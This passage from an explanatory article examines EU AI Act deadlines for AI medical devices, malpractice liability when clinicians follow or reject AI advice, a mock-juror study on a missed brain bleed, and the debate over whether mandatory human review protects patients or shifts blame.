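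The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

The 2028 date applies to most medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that AI that is a medical device counts as high-risk under Annex I if an independent body must assess it before sale. Most diagnostic imaging and decision support software needs such an assessment. Some lower-risk devices, which manufacturers can certify themselves, may fall outside the rules.

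Many products will be exempt from the rules for longer. Under the amended Act, a system already on the market before the rules apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council specify that this exemption covers a whole model range. If a company sells one copy of its X-ray software in July 2028, it can keep selling the same version for years without meeting Article 14. This could discourage improvements. If fixing a known fault counted as a significant change, the company would have to make the whole product comply with the Act, whereas leaving the fault alone would create no new obligations under these rules. Existing medical device law would still apply.

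Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, which applies in any case. This may bring some older software in public hospitals under the rules.

One duty relevant to automation bias already applies, but the Omnibus weakened it. The original Act required organisations to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough. Organisations now only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

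The 2028 rules could also change before they take effect. In the Omnibus, lawmakers rejected industry associations' request that the EU apply the AI requirements through medical device law alone. But a separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework and limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing. The EU could also waive particular requirements that device law already covers.

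### Blame for following advice and for rejecting it

When a patient sues for malpractice, the court generally asks whether the clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and whether this caused harm. The patient's lawyer can argue that she should have used her own judgement if she followed a wrong AI recommendation, or that she had the correct diagnosis available if she rejected a right one.

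In England, a judge normally decides medical negligence cases without a jury. Under the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did. Since the Bolitho case of 1997, that opinion must also withstand logical analysis. Doctors may not yet agree on when to follow a new AI tool's advice, so expert witnesses could reasonably support either following or rejecting it.

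Fear of blame can push a clinician's decisions away from what is best for the patient. Suppose she has to accept or reject a yes-or-no recommendation, and a mistake in either direction would harm the patient equally. She should reject it if it is more likely to be wrong than right. For her own protection, however, she would reject it only if

q × F > (1 − q) × R

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, F the legal cost to her of following wrong advice and R the legal cost of rejecting right advice. If R is twice F, she protects herself by following the advice until the chance that it is wrong exceeds two-thirds. If F is twice R, she protects herself by rejecting it once that chance exceeds one-third, which would produce underreliance.

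Hindsight may make it legally riskier for clinicians to reject AI advice. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 head scans, 20 show a bleed, and an AI flags 18 of these along with 98 scans that show none. A radiologist who dismisses all 98 false alarms and one correct flag is right in 98 of her 99 dismissals. If one of them reaches court, it will be the mistake, and the jury will learn that the AI had flagged the bleed. Her lawyer could explain how often the AI raises false alarms, but the jury might still find it hard to ignore a flag that proved correct.

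### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

A 2026 study in Nature Health asked 282 mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that he had breached the duty of care when he had read the scan once, compared with 53% when he had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

The radiologist missed the same bleed in both versions, so the mock jurors seem to have given him credit for extra care. If half of them judged each version, the gap of about 22 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The result covers only one type of case, and a finding of breach is only part of a malpractice verdict.

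The simplest way for a radiologist to avoid this kind of lawsuit is to agree with the AI whenever it flags something. In the example with 1,000 scans, that would mean reporting possible bleeds in 98 people who have none, some of whom might have further scans or spend a night in hospital. The mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed what the AI had found, so the study did not test whether they would be equally harsh on one who followed a false alarm. If they would be more forgiving, radiologists would have a legal incentive to defer to the AI.

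The other response is to read every scan twice. If the second reading takes one minute, a radiologist who reports 50 scans a day needs 50 more minutes. The extra time might be worthwhile if it caught more errors, but trials have not yet shown that deciding before seeing the AI's answer catches more. Even with two readings, more than half of the mock jurors found a breach. Hospitals could pay for second readings that look careful in court but make little difference to patients.

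Saving a doctor's initial diagnosis, made before she sees the AI's, also has legal risks. If she switches from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one, the record will show that she had the right answer and gave it up. If she keeps her own wrong diagnosis, it will show that she had a second chance to correct it. But the record can also prove that she formed her own opinion, which could help her if a patient accuses her of copying the AI. Researchers and hospitals could use these records to measure overreliance, but clinicians may be reluctant to keep them if lawyers can obtain them.

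### Does human review protect patients or shift the blame?

Supporters of mandatory review can point to errors that clinicians catch. In the intensive care simulation at Imperial College London, physicians stopped 83% of dangerous drug and fluid doses. A clinician may also know things missing from the record, such as a patient's decision to refuse intensive care. Review gives the patient an identifiable person who can answer questions and change the plan. Without it, nobody could stop an AI's mistake from becoming the patient's treatment.

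Critics answer that a law can require a person to review advice without making her able to do it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, argues that people often cannot provide the oversight of government algorithms that policies expect of them, and that requiring it can make faulty systems seem acceptable.

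Under the US exemption, a vendor avoids device regulation partly by enabling clinicians to review its software's advice, so their review matters most for software whose accuracy the FDA has not examined. If the review fails, the clinician is the easiest person to blame. Sánchez observes that an identifiable, licensed person is accountable for an unaided clinical decision, while accountability for algorithmic advice is spread among developers, the organisations that deploy it and its users.

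The criticism is more convincing for some errors than for others. An intensive care physician can reasonably be expected to notice when an AI recommends stopping the drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure. But no doctor treating one patient at a time could have discovered that the first Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan. Discovering that took an analysis of more than 38,000 hospital stays. The hospital had the data for such an analysis, and the vendor knew how it had built the model, so both were in a much better position than the doctors to find the fault.

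The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because who must review advice is a separate question from who should pay for a mistake. A legislature could require a clinician to review every recommendation but hold the vendor or hospital liable for errors that a competent reviewer could not have detected in the time available. Courts would then need evidence of what competent reviewers detect. Hospitals could gather it by giving clinicians simulated cases with planted errors, under the same time limits as on the ward. If most of them missed an error, it would be hard to argue that a doctor sued over that error should have caught it.
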